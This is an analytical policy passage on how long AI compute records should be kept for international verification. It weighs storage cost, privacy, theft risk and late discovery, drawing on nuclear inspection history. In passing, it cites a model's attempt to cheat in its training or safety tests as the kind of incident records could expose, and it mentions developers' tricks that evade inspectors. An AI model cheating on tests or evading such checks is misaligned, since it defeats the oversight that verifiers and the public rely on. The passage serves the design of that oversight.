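No technical calculation gives a single right retention period for AI compute records. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says that in the 1963 test-ban talks, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept rather than a seismological calculation. Setting a retention period would involve the same kind of judgement.

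Five years is more than three times the median model lifetime that Ku and Siddiqui found. Ansari cites research showing that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that continued for five years, the largest training runs would grow about a thousandfold, and a secret run that rivalled today's largest would be small by comparison. Plutonium does not lose its military value in this way, which is a reason not to copy the longest nuclear retention periods. An old violation would still matter, however, if the developer had built later models on it or if it showed that the developer's declarations were unreliable.

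Cost is a fairly weak reason for short retention. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping users' data for a month would add about 0.01% to the cost of processing it, assuming a two-terabyte drive costs $90 and lasts a year. On the same assumptions, five years of storage would add about 1%. Checkpoints are bulkier, but 1,000 copies of a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, would fit on about $9,000 worth of these drives. Copies that also let the developer resume training exactly would take several times as much space, but storing them would still be cheap compared with a training run costing millions.

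Privacy and security are much better reasons to limit what is kept. Baker and colleagues warn that storing users' questions may conflict with data protection rules. Each checkpoint is also a copy of the model that a thief could run. The IAEA faced a similar choice in South Africa, where it recommended destroying sensitive weapons drawings even though they were evidence. Encryption reduces the risk, and Baker and colleagues also suggest exempting customers with small amounts of data. But a spy would still have five years to try to open an archive kept that long for inspectors.

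The main argument for long retention is that people discover problems late. The IAEA took 22 years to link Iran's 2003 drilling to the laboratory's uranium metal, and Japan announced the Tokai shortfall after 25 years of operation. AI has no comparable history of inspections, so this argument applies to it only by analogy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one possible use for old records. Data centres would have to routinely make verifiable records of most of their work, before anyone knew which incident mattered. States could then check later claims about a particular incident, such as a model's attempt to cheat in its training or safety tests.

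Inspection methods may also improve, so Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could securely save programs until inspectors can better detect malicious code in them. A developer might then hesitate to use a trick that inspectors would miss today, because they could catch it in three years. But an archive only helps inspectors detect violations afterwards, and detection in three years would not undo the harm from a dangerous model that had already spread. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* therefore favours technology that monitors computing as it happens and ideally blocks violations.

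The two sides are partly arguing about different records. The privacy objection applies mainly to users' questions, the model's answers and training data, while a verifier would trace accumulated gaps mostly through chip-hours, utilization and power readings, which are far less sensitive. An operator could delete January's questions within days and keep that month's power log for five years. The verifier could then recalculate how much work the chips had done, but to confirm the inference the operator had declared, it would have to rely on checks it had made before the questions were deleted.
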